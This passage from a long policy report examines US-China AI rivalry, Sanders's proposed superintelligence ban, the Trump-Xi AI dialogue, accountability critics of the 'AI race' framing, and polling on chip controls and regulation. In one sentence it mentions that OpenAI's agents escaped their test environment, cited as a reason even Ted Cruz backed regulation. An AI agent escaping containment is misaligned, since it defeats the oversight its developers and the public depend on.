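Sanders kept his older complaints when he added this fear. Announcing the bill, he said that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". His wish to cooperate with Beijing also stayed the same for at least five years. He rejected confrontation before he showed any public interest in superintelligence, so a shorter timeline can't explain why he prefers a treaty with China to a race against it, though it may explain why he now wants a ban.

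He is therefore a clear counterexample to the sorting thesis if judged by his reasons from 2021, but the reasons he gave in September 2026 put him with Kokotajlo and MIRI, though he named no date for superintelligence when he presented the bill.

### What would the bill do?

The Sanders bill would permanently ban anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026) in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

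The first definition is much broader than the word's usual meaning. It covers AI that is better than people at most tasks, which is closer to what this report calls AGI, and a prosecutor might soon argue that an existing model qualifies. This matters because some violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

A separate pause would cover "advanced" AI, meaning systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, so an American company could still train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and federal approval before they deployed it.

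Whoever ran the department would have much control over how long the pause lasted. A president who disliked the bill could staff the department quickly and set weak rules, while one who liked it could leave some posts empty for years.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". But the bill would bind only the United States, so even some people who share Sanders's fears would want the treaty first. Others, like Kokotajlo, would have the United States act first and invite China to follow.

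Fortune wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Republicans' losses in the November midterms may slightly improve its chances, but Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump would have to sign it.

### Progressives who want tighter controls

Elizabeth Warren is as hostile to powerful companies as Sanders is, but while he sees corporate power as a reason to stop the race, she sees it as a reason for Congress to stop Nvidia from selling advanced chips to China.

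The two positions are compatible. Sanders's call for a treaty doesn't require America to sell China chips, and a senator could vote for Warren's limits now and a treaty later. But the difference shows that distrust of corporations doesn't determine a person's views on China policy. Warren's position would make no sense to someone who believes, as the Cairo Review essay argues, that the controls themselves are wrecking relations.

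### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the dialogue isn't specifically about superintelligence. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

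Neither government accepted a limit on what its companies can build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the AI safety channel, or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

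This is roughly what one would expect from two governments that both want to win. A week before the summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. Trump said the same month, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

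On 10 November Bessent said the US and China expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent described no way for either country to check how the other's weapons operate.

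It's unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. AsiaOne and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describe the leaders' talks in Shenzhen but report no separate session on AI.

### Is Beijing playing for time?

China hawks have long suspected that Beijing uses talks to gain time or concessions. On this view, Chinese officials will discuss AI safety for years, promise little, and demand that the US loosen its export controls in return for any progress.

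There is some evidence for this. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry, and the two sides held no second round before the Biden administration left office. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue with the Trump administration took place inside the September trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Officials who discuss AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs can easily trade one for the other. China also says it wants the main channel for governing AI to be the United Nations, where it has a Security Council veto and the support of many members (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

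But so far Beijing doesn't appear to have won a concession on chips from the AI talks. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

The dialogue with China hasn't given Beijing time to catch up either, because it hasn't required American companies to slow down. The worry that talks let China gain time would be much more serious if Congress passed Sanders's pause before China had agreed to anything.

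It's also not obvious that China is the one avoiding commitments. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi could have asked for coordination knowing that Trump would refuse. An American offer of mutual inspections would test his sincerity much better, but Trump hasn't made one.

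Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so Beijing will soon have a chance to ask for chips.

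## Is the China race a cover for deregulation, as accountability critics say?

Advocates of restraint fear that talk of an AI race will lead to war, while accountability critics object to how such talk affects American law. These critics want companies to answer for harm that AI is already doing, such as discriminatory decisions and intrusive surveillance, and they think companies use fear of China to avoid doing so.

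The best-known of these critics work at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group. Its *US-China AI Race* (April 2023) argued that industry and national security figures were increasingly citing a "so-called 'AI race'" to resist regulation of the biggest technology companies, particularly on competition and privacy.

### Doubting AGI without wanting to sell to the world

The AI Now Institute doubts that AGI is close and thinks the idea mostly serves the companies that promote it. Its *AI's False Gods* (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine that can cure diseases and fix the climate is about to arrive, anyone who asks about its electricity use or its owners' market power seems petty. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the rapid advances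 of 2026, so it's now poor evidence that AGI is far away.

AI Now rejects American dominance in AI, a goal that both sides of the chip dispute share. Under the sorting thesis, people who doubt AGI should want American companies to sell chips and software to as much of the world as possible, but AI Now doesn't. Nvidia encourages governments to build "sovereign AI", meaning AI that runs on their own infrastructure, and AI Now describes this as a way for Nvidia to find more customers. AI Now doesn't side with the China hawks either. It counts chip controls among Washington's favours to the leading AI companies, though it accepts that the controls hurt Nvidia.

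The AI Now Institute also criticizes people who warn that AI might kill everyone. It says they make flawed systems sound all-powerful, which strengthens the case for keeping AI from China and distracts lawmakers from the people AI already harms. In November 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, still contrasted real safety concerns with what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims". This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, even Ted Cruz has helped draft a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, so fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to be protecting the industry from regulation.

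Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case for regulation on a long timeline in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet. After a better model is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and workers, organisations and laws have to adapt. These steps are slow, especially where mistakes can kill people, so they expect the economic transformation to take decades even if the models improve quickly.

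If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country gains little from being a few months ahead in the laboratory and much more from using AI well, so it has little reason to skip regulation to win a race. They also think good rules can speed up adoption. They cite an American law from 2000 that made electronic signatures valid, which helped businesses trade online.

They want companies to report accidents, and they support whistleblower protection, more competition and better defences against misuse. But they oppose licences for building powerful models and bans on publishing them. They think such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and fail badly if anyone got round them. They would probably reject most of Sanders's bill.

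This argument is about how quickly people adopt AI, so better models don't refute it. It is weakest for AI research, because an AI company can use its own models to build better ones without anyone's permission, while a hospital needs regulators, doctors and patients to accept a new AI system.

### What companies have said about China

Accountability critics make a weaker claim, that companies use the race with China to argue against rules, and a stronger one, that the race is largely an invention for that purpose.

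The record supports the weak claim. Transformer collected these examples:

| Year | Who | What was at stake | The argument about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate | Limits on technology such as facial recognition | America would "fall behind Chinese competitors" |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
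| 2025 | American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta | State AI laws | A patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead" |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in its submission to the White House | Data centres, government use of AI, copyright | The requests would help American AI prevail over China's |

AI Now adds that opponents cited the race when they fought a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

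Zuckerberg was testifying after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He accepted that companies should get special consent before using facial recognition, but warned Congress not to restrict it too much. Chinese companies did become leaders in the technology. Yet in 2021 Facebook decided to shut down its own facial recognition system, and it's hard to see what America lost. Zuckerberg still makes a similar argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him in August 2026 calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

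California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Many of the bill's opponents made arguments that didn't depend on China. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Newsom they were worried about "the innovation economy of California", and in his veto message Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. An investment firm did use the China argument in the campaign against the bill, but nobody has shown that this argument decided the outcome.

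American Edge said in Facebook and television advertisements that America was in an AI race with China and had to protect its "competitive edge". American Edge's chief executive, Doug Kelly, explicitly linked the race to regulation when he argued against state laws.

Companies use the race with China to seek government help as well as deregulation. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. Most of the proposals that Transformer lists were requests for help, such as faster construction of data centres and more use of AI by the government. The copyright request is closer to deregulation, because OpenAI wanted fewer restrictions on the material it could use to train its models. AI Now similarly distinguishes an older "AI arms race", which companies used to fight regulation, from an "AI arms race 2.0", which they also use to obtain subsidies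 and investment.

In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Khlaaf says that companies promise military benefits they haven't demonstrated, and that the race helps them "avert safety and security scrutiny".

Politicians sometimes reject the race with China as a reason to deregulate even when they accept that there is a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Cruz telling a Senate hearing in May 2025 that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell agreeing that "we want to win against China". Less than two months later, Cantwell helped defeat Cruz's ban on state AI laws.

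### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, comes closest to defending the strong claim. Unlike the researchers at AI Now, he isn't an AGI sceptic. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he concluded that the idea of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In September 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, that the real race is between American companies.

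The Chinese government's plans mostly support him. Neither the AI+ Initiative, its main blueprint, nor the fifteenth Five-Year Plan commits the country to building AGI. Transformer describes the initiative's most urgent aims as growing the economy and coping with demographic problems. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that the Five-Year Plan makes "embodied AI", which includes robots and self-driving vehicles, a target industry. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan summed up the Chinese view as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning officials take AI very seriously but aren't organising their policy around AGI.

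Spending also suggests that Chinese companies are not desperate to build AGI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, has raised about $2 billion in all, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But low spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese companies have less money and can't buy all the chips they want. A lab that was desperate to build AGI might spend just as little.

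The laboratories' statements are harder to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, both talk about pursuing AGI. Some prominent Chinese scientists want AGI but doubt that larger language models will produce it. One of them, Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, thinks such AI has to be able to interact with the physical world.

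*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatens human survival. The *Qiushi* article shows that people close to the leadership are discussing an intelligence explosion, but it isn't evidence that Beijing wants to cause one. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

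Chinese AI developers are certainly competing hard. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and other tasks. A Lowy Institute essay questions whether superintelligence would give any country a decisive advantage, but describes the Chinese companies as "doggedly in pursuit" of the Americans.

The evidence therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claims about the government more strongly than his claims about the companies. Beijing could be running a secret AGI project, but it would need enormous numbers of chips, and China's best-known companies already complain that they don't have enough.

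### Who made up the race?

Even if Beijing isn't racing to AGI, American companies didn't necessarily invent the race to escape regulation. American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The Chinese government set that goal itself, though it never said the goal was AGI.

American government bodies then spread the alarm. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that America would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. In 2024 another commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Industry was involved too, since Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 2021 commission. But governments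 can become alarmed without much prompting from industry. AI Now points out that the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on advanced computing in the 1980s, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI.

The best evidence that a company made up a Chinese threat comes from 2017. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that he was using the warning as "a sales pitch". But Altman may have believed it, and he was asking for money, not weaker rules.

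The chip controls are a bigger problem for the strong claim. The Biden officials who worried most about losing an AGI race used that worry to justify restrictions that cost Nvidia sales in China. Chipmakers would be unlikely to invent an argument that reduced their own sales. Rendall and colleagues think some people who promote the race are sincere, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. They also point out that America has repeatedly loosened the controls, which is odd for a country in a race.

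Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer aren't independent sources, because Transformer based much of its article on a paper he co-wrote. Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, is a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks. Still, the public statements the article quotes are easy to check, and they are strong evidence for the weak claim. The strong claim is mostly wrong, because the fear of China that companies exploited and sometimes exaggerated also had other sources.

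Like the advocates of restraint, Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that American talk of a race will persuade Beijing to join one. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan opened by saying the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures, according to Transformer. Chinese laboratories' interest in self-improving AI could be partly a reaction to American talk, although they might simply be copying American ones.

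### What if the race is real?

Many hawks accept that Beijing isn't fixated on AGI but think America is in a race anyway. The Daily Caller opinion article *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) argued that China is competing to spread its AI cheaply rather than to build the best AI. A country could win that contest without building AGI. Zuckerberg's 2018 warning was about facial recognition, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about AGI doesn't refute it.

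David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, agrees with the critics that Americans often bring up the race to justify policies they already wanted. But he told Brookings that the race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America.

A company can also profit from a true argument. Nvidia's interest in selling chips doesn't show that chip sales are harmful, and Meta's interest in avoiding state laws doesn't show that those laws are harmless. The strength of the race argument depends on how much a particular rule would slow American companies. If China is seven months behind, a safety test that delays each new model by three weeks would use up about a tenth of the American lead. A privacy or antitrust law might use up none of it. But twenty small delays could add up to a large one, which is the most reasonable version of the companies' complaint.

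Some people who believe in the race want more regulation because of it. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, telling a House hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". He wanted strict enforcement of the ban on selling advanced chips to China. AEI's *Our AI race with China* reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, who gave the seven-month estimate, asked Congress to set security standards for the leading laboratories and to fund the government centre that evaluates AI models. Poor security at an American laboratory could let China obtain its models, so such rules help America stay ahead. They would do much less for someone wrongly rejected for a job by an AI system, and AI Now would still want other laws.

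Anthropic is another partial exception. It first opposed SB 1047, then said it wasn't certain but that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." AI Now treats this as evidence that the company's commitment to regulation is weak. It's also evidence that a company can worry a great deal about Chinese AI and still give a safety bill some support.

### China regulates AI too

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", he said, according to Transformer. But China already regulated AI more than his remark implied. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

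Yu (2026) writes in *China's Approach to AI* that observers often call the country's approach "vertical". That means it has separate rules for particular uses of AI, whereas the European Union has one broad law. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported in The Wire China that the Chinese government had been working on a general AI law since 2023, and that a 2024 Party resolution proposed a system for overseeing AI security. They also noted that Chinese policy experts had launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

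Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier under these rules, which counts against the idea that regulation must make a country lose the race. But many of the rules exist to enforce censorship. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes a leadership that wants AI throughout the economy in forms it can "monitor and steer". We can't learn from a rule that stops a chatbot from criticising Xi Jinping how much American companies would lose by testing their models for dangerous abilities. China's rules refute the claim that it leaves AI unregulated, but each American rule still needs its own estimate of costs and benefits.

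### Would a shorter timeline change the critics' minds?

AI Now would have little reason to change its position if it learned that AGI was two years away. It already argues that AGI would concentrate more power in the companies that control computing power, data and customers, and a shorter timeline would make that concern more urgent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would have more to reconsider. They prefer gradual rules to emergency limits partly because they expect society to have decades to adapt. If AI could transform the economy in two years, accident reports and whistleblower protections might come too late to help much. They might then accept some of the limits they now oppose, although they would still worry about who controlled the technology.

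## Do Americans want both toughness on China and strict AI rules?

Few Americans belong to any of the factions described so far, but many seem to agree with Josh Hawley that the US should keep advanced technology from China and adopt stricter rules for AI at home. Polls from 2025 and 2026 usually find a majority for each view, but it's harder to tell how many people hold both. Hardly anyone ranks either issue among their top concerns.

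### How do Americans see China?

In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), 37% of adults called China a rival and 21% an adversary. Another 18% called it a necessary partner, 2% called it an ally, and 21% didn't know.

This hostility is fairly mild. The share who call China an adversary has fallen from 29% in 2021, and 72% would support a deal that cut tariffs on Chinese goods if China bought more American farm products. People also saw China's growing economic power as a greater threat than its growing military power, by 56% to 29%, so the public's main worry differs from the one Mast and Pottinger emphasise.

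The public seems to accept one important part of the military case for chip controls. Cass's think tank, American Compass, hired YouGov to survey 1,000 people in May 2026. When asked about selling technology to China, 70% said that the Communist Party controls both companies and the army, so anything that helps one can help the other. But 66% wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation at his Beijing summit that month, and only 12% wanted a hard line.

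### Do they want to keep chips from China?

The Chicago Council found that 69% would prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. When American Compass asked specifically about AI chips, 58% said they would ban all sales, 33% would sell only chips a year or two behind the best, and 9% would sell the best ones.

American Compass campaigns for a complete ban, and its question slightly favors one. The question included the argument that American companies could lead the Chinese market, followed by the reply that China would never let them, but it included no reply to the argument for prohibiting sales.

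The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, asked likely voters about three chip bills in Congress. In the institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), 66% supported the OVERWATCH Act, 63% the MATCH Act and 60% the Chip Security Act, and no more than 15% opposed any of them. The MATCH question, printed in the institute's *Toplines AIPI National Export Controls* (2026), described the bill in a sentence and offered no argument against it, yet 23% still weren't sure.

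### Do they want rules or speed?

Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% said yes, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in technology and had no obvious reason to want this result. But support for keeping rules doesn't establish support for strict ones, and Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

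A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 is better evidence that people want *more* regulation. It found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much.

Voters don't seem persuaded by politicians' usual argument against AI regulation, which is that it would help China win. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development, to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll by the firm Change Research that stated the tradeoff more explicitly. Most voters wanted stricter rules even if America might give up its lead to China, and more Republicans took that side than opposed it.

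However, many of these voters may not have thought America had a lead to lose. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 12% said the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% said China was ahead, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Someone who thinks China is ahead would not see risking the American lead as a sacrifice. The best American models are in fact ahead, and nobody knows how voters would answer if they knew that.

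*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll on this trade-off, conducted for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens. The result agrees with Gallup's, but the coalition had an obvious reason to publish it.

| Poll | When | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, with NPR and Ipsos | March and May 2026 | 1,025 and 1,018 adults | Prohibit sales of sensitive high-tech products to China? | 69% in favour |
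| American Compass (Cass's think tank), by YouGov; advocate | 1–5 May 2026 | 1,000, matched to registered voters | Sell China the best AI chips, only older ones, or none? | Best 9%, older 33%, none 58% |
| AI Policy Institute; advocate | 18 June 2026 | 1,023 likely voters | Support or oppose the OVERWATCH Act? | 66% to 13% |
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 2025 | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% to 9% |
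| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | US adults | Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, too much 8% |
| Balara, for Fox News | December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz, for Change Research | 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if America might cede its lead to China? | Majority in favour |
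| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads in AI? | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |

### How much does the wording matter?

Support for an AI ban can depend heavily on the alternative pollsters offer. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Voters preferred the standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, so the poll is much better evidence that they want some rules than that they want AI development to stop.

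Offering a neutral option also has a big effect on measured support. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* reports an April 2025 survey of 1,000 adults about policies that "restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI". 40% approved, far below the Chicago Council's 69%, but 44% neither approved nor disapproved. Among people who took a side, 70% approved, which is close to the Chicago Council's figure. Few people opposed restrictions in either poll, and much of the support probably comes from people who would choose a neutral option if they had one.

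Polls on whether America needs to lead in AI show the same thing. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew's 43% looks much lower, but adding the people who said "somewhat important" makes it 77%. American Compass let people say that "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress", and a quarter of them did. Only 50% then said that winning was very or somewhat important. (The think tank's summary says 54%, but its chart adds up to 50%.)

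Mentioning a rival can also move people towards racing. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported developing autonomous AI weapons and 48% opposed it. If other countries built such weapons first, 53% would support it and 32% would oppose it. This shift isn't purely an effect of wording, because a person's support for a weapon can sensibly depend on whether an enemy has one. To isolate the effect of naming China, a pollster would have to ask everyone the same question about AI rules but mention China to only a random half of the sample.

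### How many people want both?

Most people can favour chip limits, and most can favour strict AI rules, without most people favouring both. Suppose that 72% favour chip limits and 60% favour strict rules. If the 28% who don't favour chip limits all favour strict rules, only 32% of the population (72 + 60 − 100) favours both. If everyone who favours strict rules also favours chip limits, the overlap is 60%. The true overlap could be anywhere from 32% to 60%.

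The Gallup survey gives a better result because its majorities are so large. It found that 80% would keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, and 79% think it important that American AI is the most advanced, so at least 59% must hold both views. But wanting America to lead is a mild kind of toughness, and it doesn't imply support for chip limits.

The best figures on technology limits come from two separate surveys. In the Chicago Council's survey, 69% of Americans wanted to keep sensitive technology from China, and in Annenberg's, 65% thought the government regulates AI too little. Together, these results imply that between 34% and 65% of Americans hold both opinions, though sampling error could move either end of that range by a few points. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 45% would hold both.

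None of these polls directly measures how many Americans want both toughness on China and strict AI rules, and majority support for each doesn't mean that most people want both. In American Compass's poll, most respondents saw China as a rival or adversary, most opposed Chinese investment in the United States, and most opposed chip exports, but only 39% gave all three answers. Even in that group, 55% wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation with China.

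### Party, age and education

Republicans are more likely to favor confronting China, and Democrats are more likely to favor regulating AI. The Chicago Council found that 87% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats would prohibit high-tech sales to China. Annenberg found that 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought there was too little AI regulation. If the two opinions are unrelated within each party, about 46% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats hold both.

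Many Republicans share the populist conservatives' position, though perhaps not the 80% of Trump's base that Tim Estes claimed. Gallup found that 79% of Republicans would keep existing safety rules even if they slowed AI down, but many of them evidently don't want new ones.

Views on American leadership in AI differ more by age than by party. In the Pew survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, compared with 26% of those under 30. Young adults are also becoming more negative about AI. According to Gallup (2026), 47% of 18- to 29-year-olds think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

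Most baby boomers and most of Generation Z oppose selling China the best chips, but they differ on whether to ban all chip sales. American Compass found that 69% of baby boomers would ban all sales, compared with 39% of Generation Z, the adults born since 1997. Another 49% of Generation Z would sell only older chips, leaving 12% who would sell China the best ones. The sample included only 122 people from Generation Z, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A young person who wants AI rules probably opposes selling China Nvidia's strongest chips, as most boomers do, without wanting to ban all sales.

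Pew also found that 50% of people with a bachelor's degree thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 39% of those without one. This may be partly because educated people know more about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries including the United States, found that people who knew more about AI also supported regulating it more, as did people who thought it was risky. Trust in technology companies made no significant difference.

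### Do AGI expectations make a difference?

None of these polls compares people's AGI timelines with their views on China, so nobody can say whether the sorting thesis holds among the public.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) comes closest. RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. Among people of the same sex, age and education, those more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but weren't significantly more or less worried about China leading. RAND concluded that this worry comes from people's general view of competition with China, not from their view of AI. This counts a little against the sorting thesis. But being familiar with AI doesn't mean expecting AGI soon, since a person can use ChatGPT every day and still think AGI is a century away.

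The American Compass poll also provides indirect evidence. Among respondents who opposed at least some chip sales, the most popular argument was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Fewer chose the argument that America is in a race and needs the biggest possible lead. People can believe AI is dangerous whether or not they expect AGI soon.

Change Research came closer to asking about timelines in February 2026, when 70% of voters said AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. If timelines shape views on China, those voters should be more likely than others to support denying China chips. Testing this would require asking the same people both questions, then comparing those of similar age and party. Even then, many respondents would probably make up a date for AGI on the spot, and a correlation might show only that hawkish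 people take AI more seriously.

### Did any of this move votes in 2026?

Very few voters ranked AI among the country's biggest problems. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% named it the biggest issue and 3% named it the second biggest, while 46% ranked the cost of living first or second. National security, where most people would probably put rivalry with China, was first or second for 8%.

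The pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal works for Republicans, got a similar result after the midterms. He said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

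CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls. This is compatible with his result, though the two seem to conflict, because a voter can choose a candidate mainly because of prices and still say that a nearby data centre mattered a lot.

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a *Newsweek* event that Democrats and Republicans voted similarly in the places that restricted data centres. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless". He also heard people ask why anyone needed more data centres when Netflix and GPS already worked.

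In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats win control of Congress. CBS found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. This fits his account but doesn't prove it, because many of them would have voted for Democrats anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

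A vote against a local data centre is very weak evidence of whether someone wants a treaty with China or a ban on H200 sales. Few voters seem likely to punish a member of Congress for voting either way on the OVERWATCH Act. Public opinion allows members to be tough on both China and AI companies but puts little pressure on them to be tough on either, so party leaders, donors and lobbyists can have a lot of influence.

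## How far do commercial interests explain the positions?

Many companies have a commercial reason to take a side on selling chips to China. Nvidia makes money when Chinese companies buy its chips, while Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that would use them. If revenue predicted a company's position on China well enough, knowing when its executives expected AGI would add little to the explanation.

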